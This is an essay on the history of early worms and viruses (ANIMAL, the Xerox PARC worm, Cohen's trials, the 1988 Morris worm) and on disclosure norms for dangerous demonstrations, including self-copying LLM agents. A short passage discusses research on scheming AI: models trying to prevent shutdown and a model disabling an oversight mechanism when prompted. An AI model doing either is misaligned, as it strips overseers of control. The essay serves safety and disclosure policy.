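# Early malware history and the norms for publicizing dangerous autonomous agent demonstrations

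## Dangerous demonstrations and the choices their authors make

A dangerous demonstration is a program or experiment that someone builds to show that some harm is possible. People have made them since the 1970s. Some copied themselves from computer to computer, some broke into systems through a particular flaw, and some recent ones run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. Their authors include academics, security companies and hobbyists, many of whom wanted to warn others. Security researchers have long argued over what such people may build, where they may test it and how much they should publish.

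Someone who has such a program working on a laptop has to decide what to publish, to whom, and when. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has passed reports of software flaws between finders and makers since 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the matter to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". After nearly three decades, CERT/CC had found no single right answer to most of the controversies over disclosure.

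### The terms

A worm is a program that runs by itself and copies itself to other machines. The program that spread across the Internet in November 1988 was a worm because it travelled over the network without a host program. A virus is code that copies itself by attaching to other programs, and it runs when they run. If someone passes an infected game to a friend, the virus starts when the friend plays the game and can attach itself to other programs on that computer.

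Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, distinguished worms from viruses by how they spread. He rejected intent and damage as criteria because outsiders often cannot establish either, so a worm that its author meant as a harmless experiment is still a worm. Spafford (1994) explained in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* that a virus has a part that spreads it and may also have a payload that does something else. An author can therefore leave out everything destructive and still have a working virus. This does not make the program safe, because many viruses contain mistakes and may do damage by accident, as Spafford noted. He added that formal definitions have worked poorly, and that the best known, from 1983, was broad enough to include compilers and text editors.

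An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a specific flaw to make a system do what it should not, such as a web request that makes a server reveal its customers' records. A proof of concept is a working example meant to show that an attack is possible, not to carry one out. A typical one opens the calculator on the tester's own computer to show that an outsider could have started any program there. An exploit or virus is in the wild when people find it spreading or in use outside laboratories and collections, for example on a company's office computers.

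Full disclosure means publishing a flaw in detail, often with an exploit, whether or not a fix exists. For example, a researcher might find a hole in a home router and post working exploit code to a public mailing list that evening. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix the flaw, then publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. The researcher would instead write to the router's maker, agree on a publication date and wait.

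In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC prefers the term "coordinated disclosure" to the older "responsible disclosure", because it finds "responsible" too vague and too likely to turn the discussion towards good and bad people. Coordination settles the order and timing of disclosure, but not how much is eventually published. Once the deadline has passed, the author may publish everything, including the exploit, or withhold part of it.

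There are quieter options too. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists three:

- no disclosure, in the hope that attackers will not find the flaw for themselves;
- private disclosure, in which a vendor warns only its own customers, which seldom works for widely used software;
- limited disclosure, in which the public learns enough to protect itself while the author withholds the proof of concept or other technical details.

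Data on what happens when people withhold a dangerous demonstration are hard to find, because the flaws stay hidden. This makes it difficult to judge publication norms by their outcomes, since the record contains many published demonstrations and very few withheld ones.

An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Asked to speed up a slow website, for example, an agent can read the server's logs, change a setting, measure again and continue until the pages load faster. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define AI agents more broadly, as systems that pursue goals with little to no human oversight. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without its maker's supervision. Someone who has saved a copy can keep using it after the maker removes the download page, whereas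 a company that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account.

A threat model is an account of who might attack, by what means, against what target, and how likely the attack is. One example is "A gang with rented tools and no programmers will try to lock the files of small hospitals, and will succeed a few times a year." CERT/CC has found that makers of internet-connected devices drastically underestimate how hostile their products' environment will be, and it expects the same of AI systems. Researchers who publish demonstrations can make the opposite mistake by assuming that an attacker would have every advantage the experiment provided.

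### Five choices

CERT/CC advises people with a flaw to report to decide whether to disclose it at all, what information to give, to whom, through which channels, and what they expect the recipients to pass on. That list starts from a flaw that already sits in somebody's product. The author of a demonstration also makes the dangerous thing, and so has decisions to take before there is anything to disclose. Five choices cover the whole course, and they make it possible to compare a worm from the 1980s with an LLM agent from 2026:

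1. What does the author build? It may be a description, one component or a complete program, with or without a payload, and it may use a real flaw or one that the author planted for the test.
2. Where does it run? The range goes from a sealed laboratory network, through machines whose owners have agreed, to the open Internet. This choice fixes the containment, meaning the measures that keep a test from affecting machines or people outside it.
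3. Whom does the author tell first? The answer may be the maker of the vulnerable product, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a journalist, or everyone at once.
4. What does the author release?
5. What does the author claim that the demonstration proves?

Building and running a dangerous demonstration can do harm even if the author publishes nothing. Attackers stand to gain from its release. The author's claims about it influence everyone else, including people who set budgets or write laws and will never read the code.

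Choosing whom to tell is harder for AI than for ordinary software. CERT/CC once issued a notice that all classifiers trained with gradient descent, a standard machine-learning method, would misclassify inputs deliberately altered to fool them. It could not work out whom to contact, because the method's inventors had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that used it. An author who shows that an agent built on an open-weight model can copy itself has a similar problem. The model's maker can change the next version, but not the copies of the model already on other people's machines.

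*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists what an AI researcher can release, from basic results and insights through detailed results, code, datasets and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. Each item most helps a different group, the people who can use it but couldn't have come up with it themselves, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". An original idea matters most to experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code matters more to moderately skilled people, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help those who lack the money to train a model. Holding back the code therefore blocks some attackers and barely slows others, so with any partial release it is worth asking which attackers its author had in mind.

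### Why publication cuts both ways

A flaw that nobody knows about doesn't get fixed. Publication can lead programmers to work on a patch, give the makers of detection tools something to detect, and help defenders argue for funding. It also prompts people to install fixes that already exist. CERT/CC observes that knowing about a vulnerability often leads organisations to install an update, and that far fewer install one when its maker hasn't disclosed what it repairs. Publishing full details also lets other researchers repeat the work and check whether it is true.

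The same detail saves attackers work. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accepts in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* that a public proof of concept can make attacks more likely. A warning without technical detail can also do harm if it reaches the public before there is anything people can do. Even purely defensive research can help attackers, because knowing how a detector works gives them a start on evading it. CERT/CC notes that a catchy name and a press campaign make a flaw no more dangerous technically, but vendors may have to move staff to it from other cases.

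Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, began with two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere, the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". He compared how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain: the information is already everywhere | Open source: many readers find and repair faults |
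| Much help to attackers | Military: secrecy pays | Information sharing: the hard case |

Swire argues that much of computer security favours openness because an attacker can probe a firewall or a mass-market program repeatedly with little effort, so a secret that survives the first attempt will eventually be discovered. A minefield is different because an attacker cannot keep probing it so easily. But the open-source case assumes that attackers learn little, that the defence improves, and that the improvement reaches everyone who needs it. Demonstrations with working code often fail the first assumption, which puts them among the hard cases in the table.

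### The two quantities that decide the balance

The risk of publishing a dangerous demonstration depends on how much it adds to what attackers already have and how quickly defenders can act on it. Suppose attackers would need a year to find a certain flaw on their own, and the vendor can repair nearly every affected machine within two weeks of hearing about it. Publishing today exposes users for two weeks, while silence leaves them open to secret attacks from next year on, indefinitely. Telling the vendor two weeks before the public avoids most of both risks. If attackers would instead need twenty years, and the fix means spending ten years installing new hardware in buildings all over the world, publishing creates a decade of exposure that would otherwise not have begun for twenty years.

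Marginal risk is the usual name for what a demonstration adds to attackers' means, beyond the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied the idea to releases of open AI models and judged the marginal risk low for one kind of misuse and considerable for another, so each threat needs its own assessment. The paper acknowledges that its framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits and leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model.

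Researchers disagree about what belongs in the baseline. Those who publish risky work often say that another group would publish the same thing within months. Shevlane and Dafoe include what attackers could discover themselves or learn from one another, but they exclude what other researchers might publish, and say each researcher should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their rule seems right for setting norms, because if every group reasons from what the others are likely to do, all of them will publish and, by that reasoning, none will have made any difference. A prediction of the damage from a single release should still take the rival group into account. Shevlane and Dafoe also object to measuring what a publication adds only against what the most capable attackers can already do, since a state intelligence service may gain nothing from published code that helps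 many weaker attackers a lot.

How quickly defenders can respond depends on whether a fix exists and how it reaches users. A website's owner can repair it for all visitors at once. Software on people's own computers often updates itself, though some owners delay. Cheap connected devices may need replacing by hand. Habits are the slowest to change. A criminal who imitates a manager's voice on the telephone exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Because AI misuse so often exploits such habits, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were mainly considering text and speech generators. Self-copying agents fall somewhere between software flaws and habits, since defenders can often close the holes through which an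 agent enters a computer, but its skill at finding new ones lies in a model that may be impossible to recall.

Both quantities apply only to attackers who mean harm. Shevlane and Dafoe recognise that accidents need separate treatment. For accidents, the author's choice of where to run the program can matter more than anything in the paper.

### Possible, unprompted, in use

People draw three conclusions from demonstrations: that a thing can be done, that a system does it unprompted, and that someone is doing it to real targets. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

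One honest success is enough to show that something is possible, provided the author describes the conditions. Showing that a system does it unprompted takes much more evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes capability, an agent's ability to perform an act, from propensity, its tendency to attempt it. A model might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing how, or might be able to prevent it on request but never do so otherwise. If the operator supplies the goal, as ChaosGPT's operator did in 2023 by telling an agent to destroy humanity, the agent's pursuit of that goal is not evidence of what it would do without the instruction.

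Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts produced wonderful anecdotes, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of sessions with his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues propose that AI researchers follow ordinary experimental practice by using control conditions, reporting counts instead of anecdotes, and stating an alternative explanation. To test a self-copying agent this way, researchers would run it many times with nothing in its instructions or surroundings that suggests copying. Many experiments don't meet this standard, even when the model is doing more than following orders. In one experiment they describe, researchers told a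 model that nothing mattered except its goal, then let it discover that it could reach the goal by disabling an oversight mechanism. The researchers didn't order the sabotage, but they strongly encouraged it, so readers need the wording of the instruction to judge the result.

Evidence that an attack is in use has to come from outside the laboratory. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities only with reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count, even against a decoy machine, but scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not. CERT/CC points out that many vulnerabilities might never be used in an attack.

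A demonstration can show that an attack is possible, but estimating the danger requires a quantitative threat model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides cyberattacks into representative scenarios, estimates the risk in each from attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then estimates how much risk AI adds. AI can add risk by making an attack more likely to succeed, increasing the number of attacks, or giving attackers access to richer and better-defended victims. A laboratory demonstration provides evidence mainly about the chance of success, and only for targets like those in the test. It provides almost no evidence about how many criminals would adopt the method or whom they would target. The modellers needed expert judgement even to convert benchmark scores into estimates of added risk.

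## The first self-copying programs: Xerox PARC and Fred Cohen, 1975–1984

In April 1974 John Walker, a programmer at a large American engineering company, wrote a guessing game called ANIMAL for Univac mainframes. Other Univac users kept asking for copies, and he got tired of mailing tapes. In January 1975, according to his account *The Animal Episode*, he added a routine called PERVADE, which copied the game into every directory the player could access. The routine exploited no flaw, and Walker took great care that it would not overwrite anyone's files. Within about a week, users exchanging tapes had carried the game from San Francisco to a machine near Washington, D.C., and within a month or so it was on many Univac installations. Walker later called it the first computer virus, but strictly it was neither a virus, because it did not attach itself to other programs, nor a worm, because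 people carried it between sites on tape.

Walker does not mention asking for permission. He hoped the game would make managers think about what a malicious author could have done, but it only amused them. Some colleagues proposed a hunter program that would replace every copy and then delete itself. Walker objected that one copy surviving on an archive tape could restart the spread. In 1976 a new Univac operating system happened to change the tables that PERVADE read. PERVADE's safety checks then found no directory fit to copy into, so it stopped spreading. Walker sent the source code to a *Scientific American* columnist in 1985.

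### The worm at Xerox PARC

Unlike Walker, who had no way to recall his program, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) could stop theirs, and they needed to.

Shoch and Hupp wanted to use the idle computers at Xerox PARC, which had more than 100 Altos on one network. Cox (2008) explains in *Worms and Distributed Computations* that an Alto could run only one program at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home. Many Altos then spent the night testing their own memory. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) described treating the Altos as a single computer with a hundred processors. They knew of earlier programs that moved between machines. In the early 1970s, a demonstration called Creeper had travelled around the Arpanet, a forerunner of the Internet. A later version sometimes copied itself, and a program called Reaper searched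 for copies to remove.

The PARC worm consisted of segments, one per machine, that regularly reported to one another. If a segment stopped reporting, the others treated it as lost, and one of them looked for an idle Alto on which to start a replacement. A segment could not take over a busy machine, because an Alto had to accept a request to restart before it would load the worm, and users could reclaim their machines by restarting them. Shoch and Hupp used separate worms to display a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, place wake-up calls by telephone, and test network connections on as many as 120 machines at once.

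Users sometimes left a disk spinning in an idle Alto. Shoch and Hupp thought that writing to it would be "a profoundly antisocial act", so they left the software for operating a disk out of every worm. They could therefore promise users that their disks were as safe as during the ordinary memory test, even if a worm malfunctioned, as one later did.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to exercise the control mechanism. The next morning they found dozens of Altos crashed. If someone restarted one, it ran its memory test briefly until the worm loaded itself again and crashed the machine. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted while moving between machines. Every new segment then crashed as it started, so the worm remained incomplete and kept searching for machines. They couldn't tell which computers held the surviving segments,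 and some of the candidates were in locked rooms.

They had built an emergency stop into the worm because of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern" about such an event. A special packet, sent from a separate control program, would halt every running segment, whatever it was doing. They sent the packet and all worm activity stopped, but about 100 dead machines remained around the building, and someone had to restart each one in person.

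Shoch and Hupp had meant no harm, but their worm still spread beyond a few machines. They could stop it because every copy already contained a stop mechanism, triggered by a packet sent over the network. If they had started writing one that morning, they would first have needed a way to get it into segments they couldn't find. They also had some luck. If their guess about corruption was right, it had spared the part of the program that recognised the packet. All the segments were also on a network that Xerox controlled, whereas no packet could have reached a copy of ANIMAL stored on tape.

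Shoch and Hupp never fully understood how a worm could grow out of control, but they found some of the causes. If a fault split the network between the two segments of a small worm, each segment would treat the other as lost and start a replacement, leaving two worms when the network was reconnected. Shoch and Hupp made segments exchange more information, and a segment that repeatedly failed to receive messages from the others would shut itself down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network, logged changes in each segment, and could shrink or stop a worm that grew beyond set limits. The watcher could act overnight, without a person having to notice the trouble and send a stop packet. After the initial test period, the worms ran without faults until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

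Shoch and Hupp circulated the work from May 1980 as *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980). The text file on the network held only the abstract and an address for ordering the rest. Their 1982 journal article explained the mechanism in prose, without program listings, and reported the accident. They claimed that computations could now move from machine to machine and were hard to control, but made no claim about attackers.

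In 1981, the Christian Science Monitor's *The worm that invades computers* gave readers a fair idea of how far the worm could spread but exaggerated what it did to the machines. The article matches Shoch and Hupp's 1982 paper on the main events, with the worm on a few machines in the evening and dozens out of action by morning. But it said of the affected machines that the worm "destroys any programs they were running", when the worm could enter only idle machines, where it typically displaced a memory test. The article mentioned the worm watcher but not the stop packet. It began with a forthcoming novel in which computer bugs bring society to a halt, and presented the worm as essentially the same thing. Further down, it explained that the worm worked only on one kind of network and computer and had little chance of escaping. Shoch and Hupp were partly responsible for the imagery, since they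 named their programs after the "tapeworm" in a John Brunner novel and opened their paper with a character boasting that his tapeworm cannot be killed.

### Cohen's five trials

Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California (USC), set out to demonstrate a danger. He wanted to write a program that looked useful, offer it to everyone on a shared computer, and let it take over their permissions. His teacher, the cryptographer Leonard Adleman, told WeLiveSecurity (2017), a site run by the anti-virus company ESET, that he had thought a test was pointless because the idea would obviously work. Cohen insisted, so Adleman asked the chairman of the computer science department for permission, and the chairman replied, "Sure, why not?" The shared machine served the department's whole faculty, its students and its administrators.

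Cohen didn't doubt the outcome either. In another interview with WeLiveSecurity (2017), he recalled that "The only question was how quickly". The trials are therefore best read as measuring speed, which he could not have worked out by reasoning alone.

He had the idea at a security seminar on 3 November 1983, and Adleman suggested the name "virus". As Cohen (1984), in *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, reported, he wrote the program in eight hours and had permission within a week. He put it inside a new utility for displaying files and announced the utility on the system's bulletin board. His precautions were much stricter than Walker's:

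- he carried out every infection by hand, so the virus did not spread unattended;
- the virus reported what it had reached and did no damage;
- it left traces that would reveal any unexpected spread;
- he kept the code in separate encrypted pieces, and cleaned the infected files afterwards.

In each of five trials, Cohen gained full rights over the system in under an hour. The shortest took less than five minutes, and the average was under 30 minutes. Even people who knew about the attack were infected. Cohen had expected to succeed, but the speed surprised him. He didn't explain how much infecting by hand affected these times, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly a virus would have gained full rights without that help.

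Cohen deliberately avoided exploiting programming flaws. On the systems he tested, a program had the permissions of whoever ran it, so a virus could pass from user to user through ordinary sharing. He therefore had no single vendor to warn and no patch to wait for. He told the administrators before the trials and demonstrated the virus to the seminar on 10 November.

### The ban

After Cohen announced the results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on their system. The ban also covered two defensive projects, one to add records that could help trace viruses and one to strengthen passwords. Cohen called the ban a "fear reaction".

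Cohen then sought permission to run trials on three other kinds of system, Tops-20, VMS and VM/370, and on a network joining several of them. During the negotiations, he and other programmers built prototypes, which took between six and 30 hours each. After several months, the administrators refused. According to Cohen, he had offered to let staff oversee every step, but the security officer would not even read the proposals. The administrators also refused to let him study logs with the private details removed.

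One site agreed, and in July 1984 Cohen got two weeks on a Univac 1108 that enforced the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules for keeping secrets from people with lower clearance. The rules still let highly cleared people run programs written by those below them, so a virus could spread to higher security levels. This time the machine had no other users, just one terminal, one printer, a system disk and accounts created for the test. Cohen had never used an 1108, but he achieved a first infection after 18 hours and showed the virus to about ten people after 26. It infected files one at a time, in about 20 seconds each, and spread to a higher security level as he had predicted.

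Using a dedicated machine made the test much safer but limited its results. The test showed that the attack was possible under rules meant to protect military secrets, but it could not show how quickly the attack would work because the machine had no ordinary users.

In August, Cohen found a way to study how fast a virus would spread without exposing users to one. He got permission to record how users on a VAX Unix system shared programs, then used the records to calculate how a virus would spread. A few people accounted for most of the sharing, and if any of the many administrators caught a virus, the whole system would probably be taken over within an hour. This agreed with the five live trials, which gave him a check on the calculation. He could also suggest simple changes, such as separate accounts for the administrators' everyday work, that he expected to slow an attack by several orders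 of magnitude.

### Whom does a ban stop?

Cohen argued that a ban on experiments would stop only trustworthy users, who wouldn't launch attacks anyway, because those who want to do damage would ignore it. If one user could attack without special knowledge or a bug in the system, so could others. He thought that forbidding controlled work would even encourage people to do it illicitly, and he pointed out that government policies for trusted systems required testers to attack those systems. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of his paper, is harsher about the administrators and calls their policies "inappropriate and inadequate". In it, Cohen thanks his helpers by first name only, because of the "sensitive nature" of the work, and writes that some had taken risks to lend "covert support".

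The administrators' reasons are known only from Cohen's and Adleman's accounts. Adleman recalled that word of the success got out, other people began to think about what such programs could do, and the chairman wanted no more experiments on his computer. His worry was reasonable, since everyone in the department depended on the machine. Many of the people whose files Cohen could now open had evidently not agreed to the trials, although the chairman had. The result also gave grounds for caution, because an attack that takes over a system in five minutes leaves little time to correct a mistake.

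Cohen's argument is convincing about malicious attackers, but it doesn't deal with accidents. The staff at PARC were trustworthy and still crashed about 100 machines. Even if a rule can't stop criminals, it can keep a well-meaning student's virus off a computer full of other people's work. The administrators' refusal to add tracing or release cleaned logs was harder to justify, since, as Cohen noted, these posed no apparent threat. A rule that moved live viruses to dedicated machines and allowed measurement everywhere else would have met most of the objections on both sides. The 1108 test and the August recordings suggest that such a rule would have been practical.

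### What Cohen released and claimed

Cohen published his timings and the approximate length of each program. The 1987 version also included outlines of simple viruses in an invented programming language. The idea reached the public sooner, after Adleman mentioned "computer viruses" to a *Los Angeles Times* reporter at a cryptography conference.

One of Cohen's main claims, which required no experiment, was that no detector can always tell whether a program is a virus. If such a detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs it on itself and infects other programs only if the answer is "not a virus". The detector would be wrong whichever answer it gave. Defenders can still write a detector for any particular virus. Cohen wrote one for his own, but he told Zandi (*Computer Virus*, a 2014 USC article) that he knew it was no real defence because he could keep writing new viruses.

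People in government took the experiments seriously. *Computer Virus Infections*, a formerly secret NSA article, called the threat very real and cited working viruses for the Univac 1108, TOPS-20, VM/370 and VMS that had taken six to 30 hours to produce. The systems and times match Cohen's, but he had only prototypes for three of the four, and he had warned that such simple examples might not reflect how viruses would behave on systems in normal use.

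Cohen was less careful in his claims about networks. In 1984 he wrote that viruses could apparently spread through them as they did through single computers, and he called this a "fairly immediate threat", although administrators had refused to let him run a trial on a network. By 1987 he was using mathematical models to estimate how quickly a virus could reach a large share of the world's computers. That year a self-copying Christmas card caused network failures across national borders, and the Internet worm followed in November 1988.

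## The Internet worm of 1988 and the attempt to withhold its code

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. The worm could infect two common types of machine running versions of the Unix operating system. It got in through a debugging feature in a mail program, a bug in a program for looking up users, guessed passwords, and settings that let people move between machines without a password. It had no payload. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) compared three reconstructions of the code and found that the worm destroyed no files and sent nothing out of a machine except copies of itself.

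*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that an analyst found traces of tests in Cornell's mail logs from 19 October onwards. Morris then ran the complete program on the open Internet without asking the machines' owners. Unlike the Xerox PARC worm, his program had no emergency stop.

### Two days of improvised repairs

When two copies of the worm met on one machine, one of them, chosen at random, was supposed to quit. But one copy in seven never checked for others, and the copies chosen to quit kept guessing passwords for some time before they stopped. Machines filled up with copies and slowed down, and some crashed. Spafford thought Morris had misunderstood how his program would spread, since someone indifferent to the result would not have tried to limit its growth.

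Morris called a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 on Thursday morning with three steps for stopping the worm. The warning did almost no good because many sites, including some that relayed mail for others, had shut down their mail to protect themselves. It took about 26 hours to reach MIT.

Keith Bostic of the University of California, Berkeley, posted the first patch just before 6 a.m. on Thursday. It blocked only one of the worm's entry routes, and machines that had installed it were reinfected. Someone else at Berkeley worked out the bug in the user-lookup program at about 8 a.m., but his colleagues did not read his message for more than 12 hours. Programmers who knew each other exchanged findings by telephone and through a mailing list that Spafford set up at Purdue University. Bostic posted a final set of patches on Friday afternoon. The National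 Computer Security Center (NCSC), a division of the National Security Agency, reported in its *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) that administrators had removed most copies within 48 hours.

People outside this circle fared worse. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site and received conflicting advice. Its staff couldn't tell which patches worked or who had written them. The experts also had trouble establishing trust with strangers. When the MIT team called Berkeley before dawn to exchange code, they struggled to convince the person who answered that they were not the attacker.

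Some of the programmers built small demonstrations to find out how the worm spread. Bill Sommerfeld of the MIT team suspected the bug in the user-lookup program and wrote a proof of concept that made the attacked program send back the word "Bozo!". His colleagues ran the live worm on a few machines separated from the campus network and learned a lot by watching which computers it tried to reach.

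### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Nobody counted the 6,000 computers that most accounts say the worm infected. *With Microscope and Tweezers* traces the figure to a Boston television crew's interview with two MIT officials on the Thursday night. The officials said the Internet had 60,000 computers, and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. The 10% was "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole Internet and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, while others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

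Even a correct rate for MIT would have been a poor guide to other places. At one centre of the research institute SRI, staff found the worm on between a third and a half of more than 120 machines, while Ohio State University escaped because the worm could not run on the types of computer it found there. Other estimates vary widely:

- A memo from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, put the number at more than a thousand by midnight on the first night.
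- The astronomer Cliff Stoll, who helped to fight the worm at Harvard, put it at about a thousand four hours later.
- A report from Stanford suggested that the worm had reached most of some 2,500 Unix machines on that campus alone.
- Spafford later wrote that it had affected less than 5% of the Internet, which would be under 3,000 machines.

The number was probably in the low thousands, and the evidence doesn't support anything more exact.

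### Whether to release the code

Morris had sent out most of the worm as compiled code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. To understand it fully, programmers had to decompile it, or reconstruct source code that they could read, change and compile again. The teams at MIT and Berkeley finished on the Friday morning, and other people soon asked MIT for copies of the reconstructed code.

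On Saturday, members of Spafford's mailing list argued over whether to hand out the code. Like most other groups, the MIT team decided not to. Eichin and Rochlis accepted that nobody could keep secret the knowledge needed to write such a worm, and wanted to publish an explanation of how this one worked. They objected to releasing source code because anyone could add a destructive line or two and recompile it, whereas writing a new worm from a description took far more knowledge. An altered version could do a lot of damage if someone released it before most sites had repaired their machines. Their colleague Jerry Saltzer argued that the code should eventually become public, and the team said it might release the code once sites had had time to install fixes.

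The National Computer Security Center held a meeting of researchers and officials in Baltimore on Tuesday 8 November. According to Spafford, the participants agreed not to release their reconstructed code to the public, because the worm used too many little-known techniques and its code would give other attackers a framework. Spafford was not at the meeting, and none of its recommendations mentions the agreement. But the Center included in the meeting's proceedings a DARPA memo of the same date, which says that the source code was not being released because many systems were still vulnerable.

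Participants did share descriptions of the worm. The organisers copied and handed out a rough routine-by-routine account that the MIT team had written. Eichin and Rochlis noted with some surprise that no software vendors came. Vendors had perhaps the best reason of anyone to see the code, because they had to repair the products that the worm had exploited.

### The request to Purdue

The next evening, Rich Kulawiec of Purdue told the mailing list that he was releasing a disassembler, which turns compiled code into a list of machine instructions, along with its output for the worm. The NCSC called several people at Purdue to get the file removed. The matter eventually reached the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file.

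In the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of ‘Virus’ Program*, Spafford said Purdue had not thought the material harmful and had removed it to be cooperative. He shared the worry that someone with much of the source code could produce something more dangerous. But hundreds of copies of the worm were already in circulation, and he called the attempt to control the information "a losing battle".

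Eichin and Rochlis, who were themselves withholding source code, thought the NCSC had picked the wrong target, because any infected site could easily produce the same list of instructions, and turning that list into a program someone could modify still took a lot of work. They also criticised the NCSC's heavy-handed treatment of people at Purdue. I think they were right on both points, because the NCSC lost goodwill by removing a list that added very little to what an attacker could already get.

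The removal also led to a false alarm. An incomplete decompiled version had reached the mailing list at about the same time, after being stuck in a mail queue for several days. Rumours about the two files led some journalists to believe that a second outbreak had brought the network down, and on 10 November a member of the MIT team had to tell a reporter that there had been none.

### How long the secrecy lasted

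Spafford published his own analysis on 29 November. It described each of the worm's routines and included patches, but left out almost all of the worm's source code. He wanted administrators to understand the program without giving anyone code they could readily turn into a new worm.

He nevertheless thought withholding the code could only be a "delaying tactic". Administrators and vendors wanted to check that they had closed every hole the worm used, and he believed studying the code might help them defend against later attacks. Some who held copies disputed this. Eichin and Rochlis argued that a good description could be more useful than the source, because it also covered the program's flaws and side effects. Such a description would meet most of the administrators' needs, although they would have to trust that it was complete.

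In the first version of his report, Spafford wrote that he knew of at least five decompiled versions of the worm by 27 November. In the revision of 8 December, he knew of at least eleven, and he was sure that at least ten times as many existed or were in progress. Part of the increase may come from people who contacted him after reading the first report. The counts cover only the groups that Spafford had heard of, so they are not evidence about malicious users.

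Withholding the code would not have delayed skilled programmers for long. MIT's team reconstructed it about 36 hours after the worm's release. Spafford asked three graduate students to adapt one of the worm's attacks to a type of machine on which that attack had failed, and they did so in less than three hours. He reported the result without printing their code.

Withholding the source could still slow down people who could edit a program but not decompile one, the group that Shevlane and Dafoe later expected published code to help most. A delay of a few weeks had some value because on 8 December some vendors had yet to issue fixes and many users had yet to install them. Secrecy would protect little once the fixes were installed. Network monitors recorded infection attempts until early December, apparently from surviving copies of the original worm rather than a new one. This doesn't show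 that withholding the code prevented a new worm, since the patches were spreading at the same time. A team in Toronto faced a similar choice in 2026 and withheld the code of a self-replicating agent.

### The recommendations and the founding of CERT

The Baltimore meeting produced eleven recommendations. The first three were to set up a coordination centre, an emergency broadcast system using telephone lines, and a team that could respond quickly to an attack. Others dealt with training, backups, shared analysis tools, and ways to check that a patch came from the person whose name was on it. The National Computer Security Center also wanted the government to maintain its ties with the "old boy network" of computer scientists who had analysed and removed the worm. Everyone present agreed to the list, but Eichin and Rochlis called some of the suggestions "motherhood and apple-pie" and doubted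 they would work.

The fifth recommendation was to have a single government office deal with the press. Almost every site had spent a lot of time answering journalists, and the NCSC feared that reporters drawing on many sites would repeat one another's errors. The figure of 6,000 and the imaginary second outbreak show that this concern was reasonable, but a central office would not necessarily have done better. The figure of 6,000 began as a guess by people who knew the network well, and a spokesman in Washington would have had no better count. Official statements could also mislead. After an intruder broke into a computer on the military network MILNET on 29 November, the Defense Communications Agency cut the network's links to the Arpanet and described this as a "test". According to Spafford, that explanation added to two days of confusion and rumour.

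DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to coordinate responses to security emergencies on the Arpanet and MILNET. Spafford wrote that the MILNET break-in, coming so soon after the worm, had prompted DARPA to act. But the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), which lists officials who cleared it by telephone on 18 November, already mentions work on such a centre at the Institute. The break-in therefore probably hastened a plan prompted by the worm. Through CERT, people could report a flaw or ask for a fix without knowing the right programmer. At first it did not cover the whole Internet, and Spafford worried that separate teams for other networks might compete over important information.

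### Did the worm do any good?

Morris was the first person tried under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. According to Kelty's *The Morris Worm* (2011), the court sentenced him to three years of probation and 400 hours of community service, fined him $10,050, and ordered him to pay for his own supervision. His appeal failed. Prosecutors used a provision that covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of at least $1,000. As worded, it required only the access to be intentional, so an experimenter who meant no damage could still violate it.

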